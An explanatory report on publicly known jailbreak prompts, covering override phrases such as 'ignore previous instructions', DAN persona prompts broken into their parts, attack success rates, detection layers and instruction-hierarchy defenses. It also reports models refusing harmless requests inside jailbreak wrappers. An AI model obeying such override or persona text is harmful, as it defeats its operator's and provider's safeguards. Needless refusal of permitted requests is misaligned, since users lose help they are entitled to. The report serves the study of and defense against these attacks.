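# Detecting publicly known jailbreak prompts: how the detectors work, how well they perform, and who is liable when they fail

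## What are these jailbreak prompts, and what is a detection layer?

A jailbreak prompt is a message written to make an AI language model produce something that its training or its operator forbids. Two kinds have circulated in public for years. An override prompt tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions, most famously with the words "ignore previous instructions". A persona prompt assigns the model a character supposedly free of the model's rules, the best known being DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". The word "jailbreak" comes from phones, where people got around the restrictions on devices such as iPhones to add their own apps (Fortune, 2023).

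A detection layer is one or more detectors placed around a model, plus the rules for what happens when one of them flags something. Businesses add these layers because a model's training does not stop every jailbreak prompt, and a bank or clinic may be held responsible for what its assistant tells a customer.

### The model and its instructions

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting a likely next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and adding it to the text. The provider, the company that develops and supplies the model, then applies safety training to make a refusal the likely continuation of certain requests. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge sample answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had extensive training of this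 sort. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), it covered controversial opinions, stereotypes, help with crimes and false claims to know about current events.

The deployer, the business that offers the model to its customers or staff, usually adds a system prompt. This is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the model receives before the user's message. A bank might use it to tell the model that it is a banking assistant, should be polite and should not recommend investments. The last instruction may be there for legal reasons. An answer that breaks one of the deployer's legal or regulatory duties is a non-compliant output, even if the provider's rules allow it.

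Safety training and system prompts influence how a model responds, but they can't guarantee that it will refuse a forbidden request. The model receives the deployer's instructions and the user's message as text to continue. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C stresses that the model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. An unprotected model is one that has its own safety training but no separate detector around it.

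### The override prompt

In September 2022 the prompt engineer Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. He told it to translate a text from English into French. The text was itself an order to ignore the directions above and return a taunt as the translation, and GPT-3 returned the taunt. It did so again after Goodside added a warning to his instruction that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not follow them.

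The software developer Simon Willison wrote up the experiments almost at once and proposed the name "prompt injection". Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, traced the weakness to the way people built products on the model, which appended whatever a user typed to a pre-written prompt. He compared it with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Within days, the first public victim was a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to reply to any mention of remote work. Users got it to disclose its instructions and threaten the president. In a follow-up post from the same week, Willison (2022) gave the override sentence in its now-standard wording.

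The pattern combines an instruction to drop the other instructions with a second instruction to do something else. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) calls it a "context ignoring attack". The second instruction is the payload, the forbidden request that a reusable jailbreak prompt carries. The paper reports on a competition that drew more than 600,000 attack prompts from some 2,800 people. The payload there was usually a fixed harmless phrase, so that the organizers could score the attempts automatically.

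### The persona prompt

DAN came from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Its author was a 22-year-old student who gave reporters only the name Walker. He told Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, that other users were building "evil" versions of the chatbot, that he meant his to be neutral, and that the prompt took him about an hour and a half of testing. A Kotaku report excerpted by Slashdot dates his first exchange with DAN to 14 December 2022. The credit is slightly uncertain because Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* names a different Reddit user as the author of the first guide, posted a day later.

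A full DAN prompt runs to a paragraph or more, and most versions draw on the same stock of parts:

- A new identity. The message gives the model a name and a character to play.
- A claimed exemption. The character has supposedly escaped the usual limits on AI systems, so the provider's rules do not apply to it.
- A ban on refusing. Since the character can do anything, no answer may state that it cannot. Some jailbreak prompts go down to the vocabulary and forbid the words that refusals usually contain, a technique that Schulhoff and colleagues list as "refusal suppression".
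- A double answer. The model has to reply to each question twice, once as ChatGPT and once as the character. In Walker's first exchange the question was the date and time. The ChatGPT half replied that it had no access to them, and the DAN half supplied both.
- A threatened penalty. This came later, with the version known as DAN 5.0, which set up a game in which ChatGPT started with 35 points, lost some whenever it slipped out of character, and would "cease to exist" at zero. The threat was empty, because users have no means of switching the model off.
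- A slot for the payload. The user adds the actual request, and everything before it can serve again for the next one.

Within days of the first post, some users found that the prompt had stopped working. They suspected that OpenAI was responsible, and they changed the wording until the prompt worked again. OpenAI declined to comment to The Washington Post. Know Your Meme dates DAN 2.0 to 16 December, DAN 3.0 to 9 January 2023 and DAN 5.0 to 4 February. Someone who changes prompts in response to a defense is called an adaptive attacker, and in this case forum users were doing it together for fun. DAN 5.0's creator told Getahun that the post was partly a test of how popular it would become compared with other DAN makers' posts.

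### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

People often use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. Willison (2024) objected to this in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters inside a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that combines a developer's trusted prompt with untrusted text. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes his test, which is that an attack counts as prompt injection only if someone has combined trusted and untrusted text. Typing a DAN prompt straight into ChatGPT to get around its safety training is therefore jailbreaking, not prompt injection.

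The override sentence can be a jailbreak or a prompt injection, depending on its target. A user who types it into ChatGPT to cancel the safety training is jailbreaking. A customer who types it into a bank's assistant to get recipes instead of banking help is overriding the deployer's system prompt. *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, documentation from Amazon's cloud business, classifies a nearly identical case as prompt injection and DAN as a jailbreak. The sentence can also arrive without the user's knowledge. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides it in a CV that a recruiter's system will score. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never accesses the system.

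People still use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" inconsistently, and Willison has more or less conceded this. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025), he recalls that people who had never heard of SQL injection guessed wrong about what his term, "prompt injection", meant. SC Media reports that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, treats jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. Microsoft says its detector for user messages targets "User Prompt injection attacks", though the same product was formerly called "Jailbreak risk detection". Anyone comparing two vendors' figures therefore has to check what each vendor counted.

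The broad sense of "jailbreak prompt" is arguably the practical one for a deployer, because customers may type much the same sentence whether they want to get past the bank's rules or the provider's, and the same detector has to catch both.

### The prompts in circulation

The fullest early record of these prompts is in *Do Anything Now* by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023). They collected 15,140 prompts that users had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 and identified 1,405 of them, about 9%, as jailbreak prompts. The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. The researchers mostly identified jailbreak prompts by the tags users had put on their posts, such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass". To check the tags, three people independently labeled a random sample of 200 jailbreak prompts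 and 200 regular ones, and they agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement). A prompt labeled this way was shared as a jailbreak but may not have worked. The researchers measured success separately, using the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden output.

Many of the 1,405 prompts are near copies. Shen and colleagues compared every pair by edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, and linked the pairs whose similarity exceeded 0.5. They then used an algorithm that finds densely linked clusters to sort the prompts into 131 "communities" of similar texts. About nine in ten communities had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small communities lasted 42 days and reached two sources, while the larger ones lasted 208 days and reached seven.

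The family the researchers call "Basic" contains DAN and its close variants, and it was the earliest and most widely spread. It first appears in the data on 8 January 2023, weeks after Walker's post, probably because the corpus has nothing from r/ChatGPT before February 2023. A second large family, "Advanced", combines the override sentence with a claim that ChatGPT is running in a special developer mode and a demand that it invent an answer when it has none. Posters freely combined override and persona prompts, so the two are not always separate types. Other families set up a fictional world, stage two characters who contradict each other, or declare the conversation an exception to the usual ethical rules.

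The average jailbreak prompt in the corpus is 555 tokens long, one and a half times the length of a regular prompt. When the researchers mapped all the prompts by meaning, most jailbreak prompts were close to ordinary requests for games and role-play. This is a problem for detector builders, because the harmless messages most like a persona prompt come from people who just want the model to play a character.

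Of the 803 accounts that shared the jailbreak prompts, 632 did so only once, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that this was mostly the work of amateurs. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for over 100 days, and one Discord user refined and shared 36 prompts in 250 days. From September 2023, more than three quarters of new jailbreak prompts appeared on websites, where anybody could copy them. The corpus covers a single year and leans heavily towards ChatGPT. On FlowGPT, the website that contributed the most jailbreak prompts, nine in ten were for GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. The corpus illustrates well what a "publicly known" jailbreak looks like but is a poor guide to prompts written since.

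### One message, from user to answer

Suppose a customer tells a bank's assistant to forget everything that came before, become a chef and explain how to bake a pizza. The bank's software joins this message to the system prompt and marks which part the customer wrote. The detector should read only that part, because a system prompt that opens by assigning the model the role of a banking assistant looks much like a persona prompt. AWS warns that on two of Amazon's interfaces, a deployer who leaves out the marks gets no filtering of prompt attacks.

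The first check is the input filter, a detector that reads the user's message before the model answers. In the sequence described in AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, if the input filter flags the message, the system discards the model's run and sends the customer a stock reply that the bank wrote in advance. If the filter doesn't flag the message, the model writes its answer and an output filter reads it. The system then replaces the answer with a stock reply, masks sensitive details in it, or passes it on unchanged. Some detection layers also use an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the message that prompted it, or a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations while it works.

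A detector can flag a message without blocking it. AWS lets the deployer choose between blocking the message and only recording the detection. Microsoft offers the same choice, calling the options "block" and "annotate", and recommends "annotate" to deployers whose filter blocks too many harmless messages.

Most detectors produce a score, and the threshold is the score above which they raise a flag. Two figures describe the result. The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of jailbreak prompts that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Imagine that the bank's assistant receives 10,000 messages in a day, that 100 of them are jailbreak prompts, and that the bank tries two thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1:

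| Threshold | Jailbreak prompts flagged, of 100 | Detection rate | Harmless messages flagged, of 9,900 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 80% | 99 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 95% | 495 | 5% |

The lower threshold catches 15 more jailbreak prompts than the higher one, but it also flags 396 more harmless messages. Even at the higher threshold, more than half of the 179 flags are on customers' harmless messages, because harmless messages outnumber jailbreak prompts by 99 to 1.

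## Why do these prompts work on a model with no detector?

An override prompt works because the model receives the deployer's instructions and the user's message as one sequence of tokens, and nothing outside the model enforces the difference between them. A persona prompt also exploits the model's training to follow instructions and play characters on request. Researchers have studied both kinds of prompt by changing them part by part and, more recently, by measuring and editing a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes and generates text.

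### One sequence of tokens

When the bank's software joins a customer's message to the system prompt, it adds short markers to show where each part starts and ends and where the answer should begin. It then converts everything, including the markers, into tokens, so the model receives, in Willison's words, "literally a list of integers". The model computes each next token from the whole list.

An operating system can stop one user from deleting another's files because it runs a check before the deletion. A language model has no such check. If it gives the system prompt more weight than the customer's message, it does so because training rewarded that in similar cases, and it may not do so when a message is unlike the ones in training. Putting special characters around the customer's text doesn't reliably prevent attacks either. Willison describes an attack that gets past such delimiters without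 using the delimiter characters.

A model can learn, to some extent, to tell its instructions from the text it is meant to work on. Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen (2025), in *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense*, describe a 2022 experiment in which they wrapped user text in tags and gave three small GPT-3 models extra training. In the training examples, the correct output treated an order inside the tags as text to be corrected or translated. Before the training, override prompts diverted the models from their task in 18% to 31% of tests, and afterwards in none. However, the published training example closely resembles the attacks, so the models may have learned the wording more than the rule. Providers have since trained models on a much larger scale to rank instructions by their source.

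### Early measurements of override prompts

In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) measured how often such attacks worked on GPT-3, which they described as the most widely deployed language model at the time. They used 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications and put an attack where the user's text would normally go. Their software assembled each attack from interchangeable parts: the two orders that make up an override prompt and, in some versions, a run of separator characters between the application's text and the attack.

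They tried two kinds of attack. In goal hijacking, the attacker tries to make the model abandon its task and print a chosen phrase. In prompt leaking, the attacker tries to make it reveal the application's instructions.

The main configuration hijacked the most capable model in 58.6% of tests when the phrase was a hostile remark about humans. The rate was 70.0% for a harmless phrase and 49.3% for a violent one. The model may already have had some resistance to violent text, although the phrases differed in other ways too. The rate ranged from 35.7% to 43.6% depending on how the command was worded, and separators raised it by up to 15 points. Prompt leaking was harder, with a direct request for the instructions working 2.9% of the time and the best rewording 23.6%.

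Sandoval and colleagues reran the attacks with the same software and added models outside the GPT-3 family. The table gives the goal-hijacking rates from both sets of tests.

| Model | Original tests | Repeat tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada (smallest) | 13.8% | 26% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 29.5% | 31% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 23.8% | 18% |
| GPT-3 Davinci (largest), version 1 | 30.5% | – |
| GPT-3 Davinci, version 2 | 58.6% | – |
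| GPT-3 Davinci, version 3 | – | 24.3% |
| GPT-2 | – | 7.9% |
| Google's T5 | – | 8.6% |
| Meta's OPT | – | 45.7% |

Both teams concluded that more capable models are easier to hijack. Sandoval and colleagues explain that a model must be able to follow arbitrary instructions before a stray one can divert it. GPT-2, for instance, tended to write text related to the attack without carrying it out. The explanation is plausible, but the numbers support it only loosely. In the repeat tests, the largest GPT-3 model was slightly less vulnerable than the smallest, and Ada's rate had almost doubled since the original tests.

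These models are obsolete, and the attacks only tried to make them print a phrase. The rates measure how easily a 2022 application could be diverted from its task, not how often a current assistant gives dangerous help.

### Two ways that safety training fails

Most persona prompts target the provider's safety training, which the GPT-3 experiments hardly addressed. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why that training fails.

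They call the first one competing objectives. A provider trains a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak prompt can make refusing conflict with the other two. For example, a user may ask the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The phrase is harmless, so the model's training favors writing it. Text that begins this way rarely continues with a refusal, so the model's training on ordinary text then favors an answer.

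The other reason is mismatched generalization. A model learns its general abilities from a large and varied body of text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range. The model can therefore understand requests in forms that its safety training never included, such as a standard computer encoding, and may answer them as if it had no safety training.

To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from the two companies' safety testing and labeled the answers by hand. Without a jailbreak prompt, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests. With the cheerful opening it answered 22%, but only 6% when the opening was a plain "Hello!". It answered 25% when given rules that forbade apologies and common refusal wording, and none when those rules were reversed. With 32 requests, these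 differences amount to five and eight answers, but both are in the direction that the competing objectives explanation predicts.

The results for encoded requests support the mismatched generalization explanation. GPT-4 answered 34% of these requests, while GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3% and gave unclear outputs to 91%, because the weaker model mostly couldn't read the encoding. Combining several methods worked far better than any simple method, and the best combination succeeded 94% of the time on GPT-4. An attacker who could pick whichever method worked on each request would have succeeded 100% of the time on all three models. Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' weights or training data, and they acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect.

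### Which parts of a DAN prompt each one explains

Most of a DAN prompt works through competing objectives. Wei and colleagues point in particular to its dense instructions for playing the character, which draw on the model's training to follow instructions, and its demand that answers begin with the character's name. That demand works like the cheerful opening, because the most likely text after DAN's name is whatever DAN would say.

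The same reasoning applies to other parts of the prompt. The double answer lets the model refuse as ChatGPT and then answer as DAN. The ban on refusing resembles the list of rules that worked on a quarter of the requests. The claimed exemption probably helps too, because characters introduced as having no rules usually behave that way in the stories a model was trained on. The threatened penalty has the least evidence behind it. It gives the model one more instruction to obey, but Wei and colleagues did not test threats separately.

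Mismatched generalization explains less about why DAN prompts work, because the request inside a DAN prompt is in plain language and the model's safety training has probably covered similar requests. Early safety training may not have covered the text around the request, a long message to a fictional AI that demands two answers in an odd format. Wei and colleagues list unusual output formats under mismatched generalization, but they discuss DAN only under competing objectives.

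Results for Claude v1.3 give some reason to think that the role-play framing mattered. Anthropic appears to have trained the model to refuse harmful role-play. The strongest of the popular role-play prompts in the study got answers to 75% of the requests from GPT-4 and 97% from GPT-3.5 Turbo, but none from Claude. One developer-mode prompt still worked on Claude for 9% of requests. If the extra training made this difference, role-play prompts probably worked on the other models partly because their safety training hadn't covered role-play. But Claude also refused a harmless request when it came inside the same role-play prompts, which suggests that it had learned to react to the framing.

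### Registering harm without refusing

Evidence from inside models suggests that when a persona prompt works, the model usually still represents the request as harmful. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) builds on two earlier findings. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a direction in a model's activations controls refusal. A direction is a pattern whose strength researchers can measure and change. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a model represents harmfulness at the tokens of the request and refusal at the tokens after it. Some jailbreak prompts weakened the refusal but left the representation of harmfulness in place.

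Chowdhury and colleagues studied which parts of a role-play prompt cause this. They used four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and 920 harmful requests from two public test sets. For each request they wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and output format, so that differences between the two would mostly reflect harm. They also wrote four role-play wrappers for the requests, which cast the model as a professional, such as a military intelligence officer or a historian of security breaches, and are much more sober than DAN. Depending on the model and test set, the models refused 41% to 99% of the bare requests, and on average 0% to 10% of the wrapped ones.

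Each wrapper has three parts. The persona gives the model its role and assignment, the scenario introduces the request as part of a situation, and the suffix states the task, rules and output format. Including or leaving out each part gives eight combinations. The table shows averages over three of the models, both test sets and all four wrappers. The remaining answers were neither refusals nor harmful help.

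| Parts around the request | Harmful help | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Added one at a time to a bare request, the parts raise harmful help by 3.7, 5.4 and 12.5 points, which sum to less than 22, but added together they raise it by 66 points. The persona adds 31 points when the scenario is already there but almost nothing alone, so a name and a job title are evidently not enough by themselves to defeat the safety training.

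The labels behind these figures are somewhat unreliable. Other language models judged the answers, and they marked about 16% of their judgments in the full four-model data as uncertain. In the worst case, adding a persona to the scenario and suffix might not increase harmful help and could even reduce it. Adding the scenario to the suffix, or the suffix to the scenario, would still increase harmful help, but the two might not strengthen each other's effect.

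The internal measurements start from the requests that a model refused when they came without a wrapper. Chowdhury and colleagues averaged the activations for the harmful requests, did the same for the harmless counterparts, and subtracted the second average from the first. This contrast shows how the model's internal state differs when the request is harmful. They took it at two places: over the tokens of the request, and over the tokens that introduce the answer, which are the last ones the model reads before it writes. If r is the contrast without the wrapper and d is the contrast with it, the score at each place is

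score = (d · r) / (r · r)

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A score near 1 means that the contrast along the original direction is as strong as before, and a score near 0 means that little of it is left. The score over the request is called harmfulness retention, and the score at the start of the answer is called refusal transfer.

On one test set, when a wrapper had overcome the refusal, harmfulness retention in the later layers of three models was 0.75 to 0.80, while refusal transfer was only 0.09 to 0.14. When the model refused despite the wrapper, refusal transfer was 0.26 to 0.30. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the contrast over the request kept 99% of its original size, while the contrast at the start of the answer kept 29%. The other test set gave the same pattern.

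Part of this gap arises because such models process text from left to right, so a suffix that comes after the request cannot change the activations over the request. High harmfulness retention is therefore less surprising than it looks, and comparing overcome and retained refusals is more informative.

Chowdhury and colleagues also edited the activations to see whether they affect the answer. In one test, they left the wrapped prompt unchanged and added the missing contrast back at the start of the answer. With the best settings, Llama-3.1-8B again refused every request under all four wrappers. The reverse edit, which removed the contrast from bare requests, prevented refusals up to 96.8% of the time. The researchers call these results exploratory because they used the same requests to develop and test the edits. The repair was also inconsistent. On Qwen3-14B, from Alibaba, it raised refusals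 by 99 points under one wrapper and by 0.2 under another.

A stricter test used 258 requests that the team had set aside, although most had appeared in earlier stages of the project. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers replaced the output of three attention heads, components that carry information between tokens, with output recorded without the scenario. This reduced harmful help by 56 points. Other edits had serious side effects. One that countered the scenario's effect raised the rate at which Google's Gemma-2-9B refused harmless requests by 87 points. The edits show that these activations influence refusal, but the edits are not a usable defense.

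Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models, because researchers need a model's weights to edit its activations. Chowdhury and colleagues tested one larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. One wrapper raised its rate of harmful help from 2.5% to 34.2%, but the model still refused about 65% of the requests, whereas the 8-billion-parameter version refused under 9% with the same wrapper. When the wrapper succeeded on the larger model, the two scores were again far apart (0.74 and 0.07). The mechanism may therefore carry over to larger models even if the success rates do not.

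### The Assistant Axis

After its first training on ordinary text, a model can continue the lines of any character. Later training teaches it to play one in particular, the helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked where this character lies among all the others a model can play.

The researchers had three open models, of 27 to 70 billion parameters, each play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The models answered the same 240 questions in each role, under five different instructions per role. The researchers then averaged the activations over the answers to get a profile of each role. The main difference between the profiles was similar in all three models, with reviewers, evaluators and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. The model's default character was very close to the professional end. The Assistant Axis is the direction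 from the average of the other roles to the default character, so a model's position on it measures how closely the model is behaving like its usual self.

The researchers tested these models on 1,100 pairs of a persona and a harmful question, drawn from an existing collection. The personas included an eco-extremist who promotes violence. The models gave harmful answers to 65.3% to 88.5% of the pairs, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% of the questions alone. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end made harmful answers much rarer, while pushing them the other way made such answers slightly more common.

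Lu and colleagues then built a gentler intervention that sets a floor on the model's position. It raises the activations to the floor when they fall below it and otherwise leaves them unchanged. With the best settings, this removed nearly 60% of the harmful answers without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The result suggests that a persona prompt moves the model away from the assistant end and that this move helps produce the harmful answer.

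Distance from the assistant explains only part of the harm. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model a role and an unrelated question, noted its position relative to the assistant, and then asked a harmful question. Position correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so most of the variation had other causes. For example, the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers. Models very near the assistant end rarely gave any.

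### How far the accounts agree

All of these accounts are compatible with the model understanding a persona prompt. In Wei and colleagues' account, the model understands the request, but the pressure to comply outweighs its training to refuse. Chowdhury and colleagues' measurements fit that account well, since the contrast between harmful and harmless requests is still present in the request and fades where the answer starts. In Lu and colleagues' account, the prompt moves the model into a character that lacks the assistant's habits, which is compatible with both Wei and colleagues' explanation and Chowdhury and colleagues' measurements.

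The two internal studies differ on how much the persona itself matters. In Chowdhury and colleagues' study, a persona alone adds under 4 points, while persona prompts in Lu and colleagues' study succeed most of the time. This is probably largely because the studies used different kinds of persona. Chowdhury and colleagues' personas are jobs, whereas many of Lu and colleagues' are characters who want to cause the harm themselves. DAN is somewhere between, a character with no particular wish to do harm but supposedly no rules against it.

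The edits also had different effects. Restoring the contrast at the start of the answer brought back refusals, while moving a model towards the assistant end mostly produced a harmless answer to the question, with only slightly more refusals in some models. The two studies probably found different parts of the process, though neither tested one direction against the other.

### Does preference training create the weakness?

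In *Blind Compliance*, Ackles and Whitson (2026) attribute the success of persona prompts to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards text that people rate highly. In their view, this makes approval the model's main goal, so the model should be susceptible to the tactics that make people comply. They compare this with research on controlling relationships. They add that newer methods, in which AI systems do much of the rating, have the same flaw because they rely on the older data.

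Their evidence is a close reading of one popular jailbreak prompt, which casts the model as someone in love with the user and treats refusal as a betrayal. The reading shows what the prompt's writer thought would work, but it can't show that preference training is why such prompts work. Other findings also count against the strong form of the claim.

Models without preference training are vulnerable too. Meta's OPT had none, and in Sandoval and colleagues' tests override prompts hijacked it more often than they hijacked any of the GPT-3 models. The comparison is imperfect, since OPT may have just copied the phrase from its input, and the attack involved no persona. Lu and colleagues provide more relevant evidence. When they pushed two models that had not yet received their assistant training along the Assistant Axis, the models described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and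 other helpful people. The range of characters therefore appears to come from the original training text. Later training selects one of them and, in the researchers' phrase, "only loosely tethers" the model to it.

Claude v1.3 is also evidence against the claim, because it had preference training and still refused the strongest role-play prompt every time. Ackles and Whitson write that efforts to make models robust to persona prompts have had minimal success, but they also report that their example was written because DAN-style prompts did not work on Claude.

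It is easier to defend the weaker claim that training a model to please its users gives it a strong tendency to do as they ask. This tendency is one side of the conflict that Wei and colleagues describe. The same stage of training also teaches the model to refuse, and without refusals nobody would need a jailbreak prompt. To separate the two effects, researchers could train two copies of one base model on examples of instructions and refusals, add preference training to only one of them, and compare how each responds to the same persona prompts.

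## Do the well-known prompts still work on current models?

The well-known prompts, in their original wording, mostly fail on the newest models from the large providers. The best of them worked on ChatGPT almost every time in early 2023, but most had stopped working by that November. Providers have since trained models to rank instructions by source, and they now test new models against old attacks. Attackers can still succeed over a longer conversation or by lying about what they are allowed to do. If a deployer runs an older or altered model, that model may lack the newer training.

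### The 2023 record

Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the 11 main families in their corpus, with questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They counted an attempt as successful only if the model answered the question. The average attack success rate on GPT-3.5 was 68.5%. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for more than 240 days.

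The effect of jailbreak prompts varied a lot by topic. GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of the questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak prompt and 51.7% with the average one. But it gave financial advice 80.0% of the time and health advice 60.0% of the time without a jailbreak prompt, and the average prompt changed these rates little (to 74.6% and 61.6%). A bank or clinic using that model could easily have got a non-compliant output from an ordinary question.

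The researchers then repeated the test on two later versions of GPT-3.5. They also tried 129 prompts from the smaller families.

| GPT-3.5 version | Question alone | Main families, average | Main families, best prompt | Smaller families, average | Smaller families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
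| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

In the November version, about 71% of the 55 prompts had success rates below 10%. The success rate for questions asked without a jailbreak prompt hardly changed, so OpenAI had not made the model stricter about the topics themselves. Adding a well-known jailbreak prompt now made the model much less likely to answer. It even refused to add 1 and 1 when the question was placed in one of the prompts that had stopped working. Shen and colleagues suspected an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. But three prompts from the smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time, and small rewordings made some of the others work again.

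### What providers changed

OpenAI has been more open about its later defenses. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains its models to reason before they answer, which helps them apply its safety policies. It also trains them against attacks generated by other models and reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on the new model. These defenses probably explain much of why famous prompts fail, since a provider can easily collect, train against and retest a prompt that has been public for years.

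Another change, instruction-hierarchy training, addresses the weakness behind override prompts by teaching the model to prioritize some sources of instructions over others. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) describes OpenAI's original method, tested on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The method ranks the system message first, the user's message second, and text from tools such as web searches last.

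The training examples covered two situations. In one, the lower-ranked instruction is compatible with the higher one. To build these examples, the researchers had a model write a request with several parts, such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split it into separate instructions. They placed these at different ranks and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request.

In the other situation, the instructions conflict. A model wrote system messages containing rules, such as a ban on legal advice, and then user messages designed to make a model break them. The training target was either the answer the model would have given without seeing the user's instruction or an answer that followed the rule. Where no useful answer was possible, the target was a refusal. The researchers give the example of a user who tells the model that it is now DAN.

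The trained model resisted attacks better on every main test, by up to 63%. Its resistance to jailbreak prompts rose by more than 30%, although Wallace and colleagues deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data, apart, it seems, from examples like the DAN one. The ranking can't fully explain that gain, because the jailbreak tests put the prompts in the system message, where nothing outranked them. The model also refused more harmless requests that came inside jailbreak prompts, so it may have learned partly to react to how such prompts look.

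### Training against an attacker

The newer version of this training uses reinforcement learning, with short programs instead of people judging the answers. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) used it on GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model. Its ranking has four levels: system, developer, user and tool. The provider controls the system level, and a bank would put its own instructions in the developer message.

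The rule for resolving conflicts is simple to write down. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers and Cᵢ the set of answers that the i-th source allows, starting from the highest rank. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose a bank's developer message forbids investment recommendations. The model should still answer in Spanish if a customer asks, because it can do so without breaking the bank's rule. If the customer demands a share tip, the model should ignore the demand, since any tip would break the rule.

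Training proceeds as follows:

1. The researchers prepare a task with a high-ranked instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a short program that checks the answer. The instruction might be to reply in a particular data format or never to reveal a PIN.
2. A second model, which has no safety guardrails, writes a message for the slot that is meant to make the first model break the instruction. It tries the message on the current version of the first model, sees whether the attack worked, and revises it, up to a fixed number of tries.
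3. The first model answers the finished prompt several times. The program rewards answers that obey the high-ranked instruction, and training adjusts the model towards them.

The attacks get harder as the model improves, because the attacker always targets the latest version. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and the model loses its reward if it refuses them. When the researchers left these tasks out, the model's score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

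Average resistance across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models. The bounty was usually $510 for each combination of model and task type, and the attackers could keep refining their messages.

| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
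| After the training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After the training, with an output monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The monitor is a second copy of the model that checks whether the answer followed the ranking. Even without the monitor, a single attempt rarely succeeded after the training, but attackers who kept trying still succeeded on about one task in nine. The training also modestly lowered the share of answers to typical ChatGPT questions that beat those of an older OpenAI model, from 71% to 66%.

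This method doesn't train directly on jailbreaks, because a simple program can't judge whether an answer is harmful. A persona prompt also might not conflict with any written instruction, so the ranking helps most when the provider or deployer puts the rule in a high-ranked message. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7% after the training.

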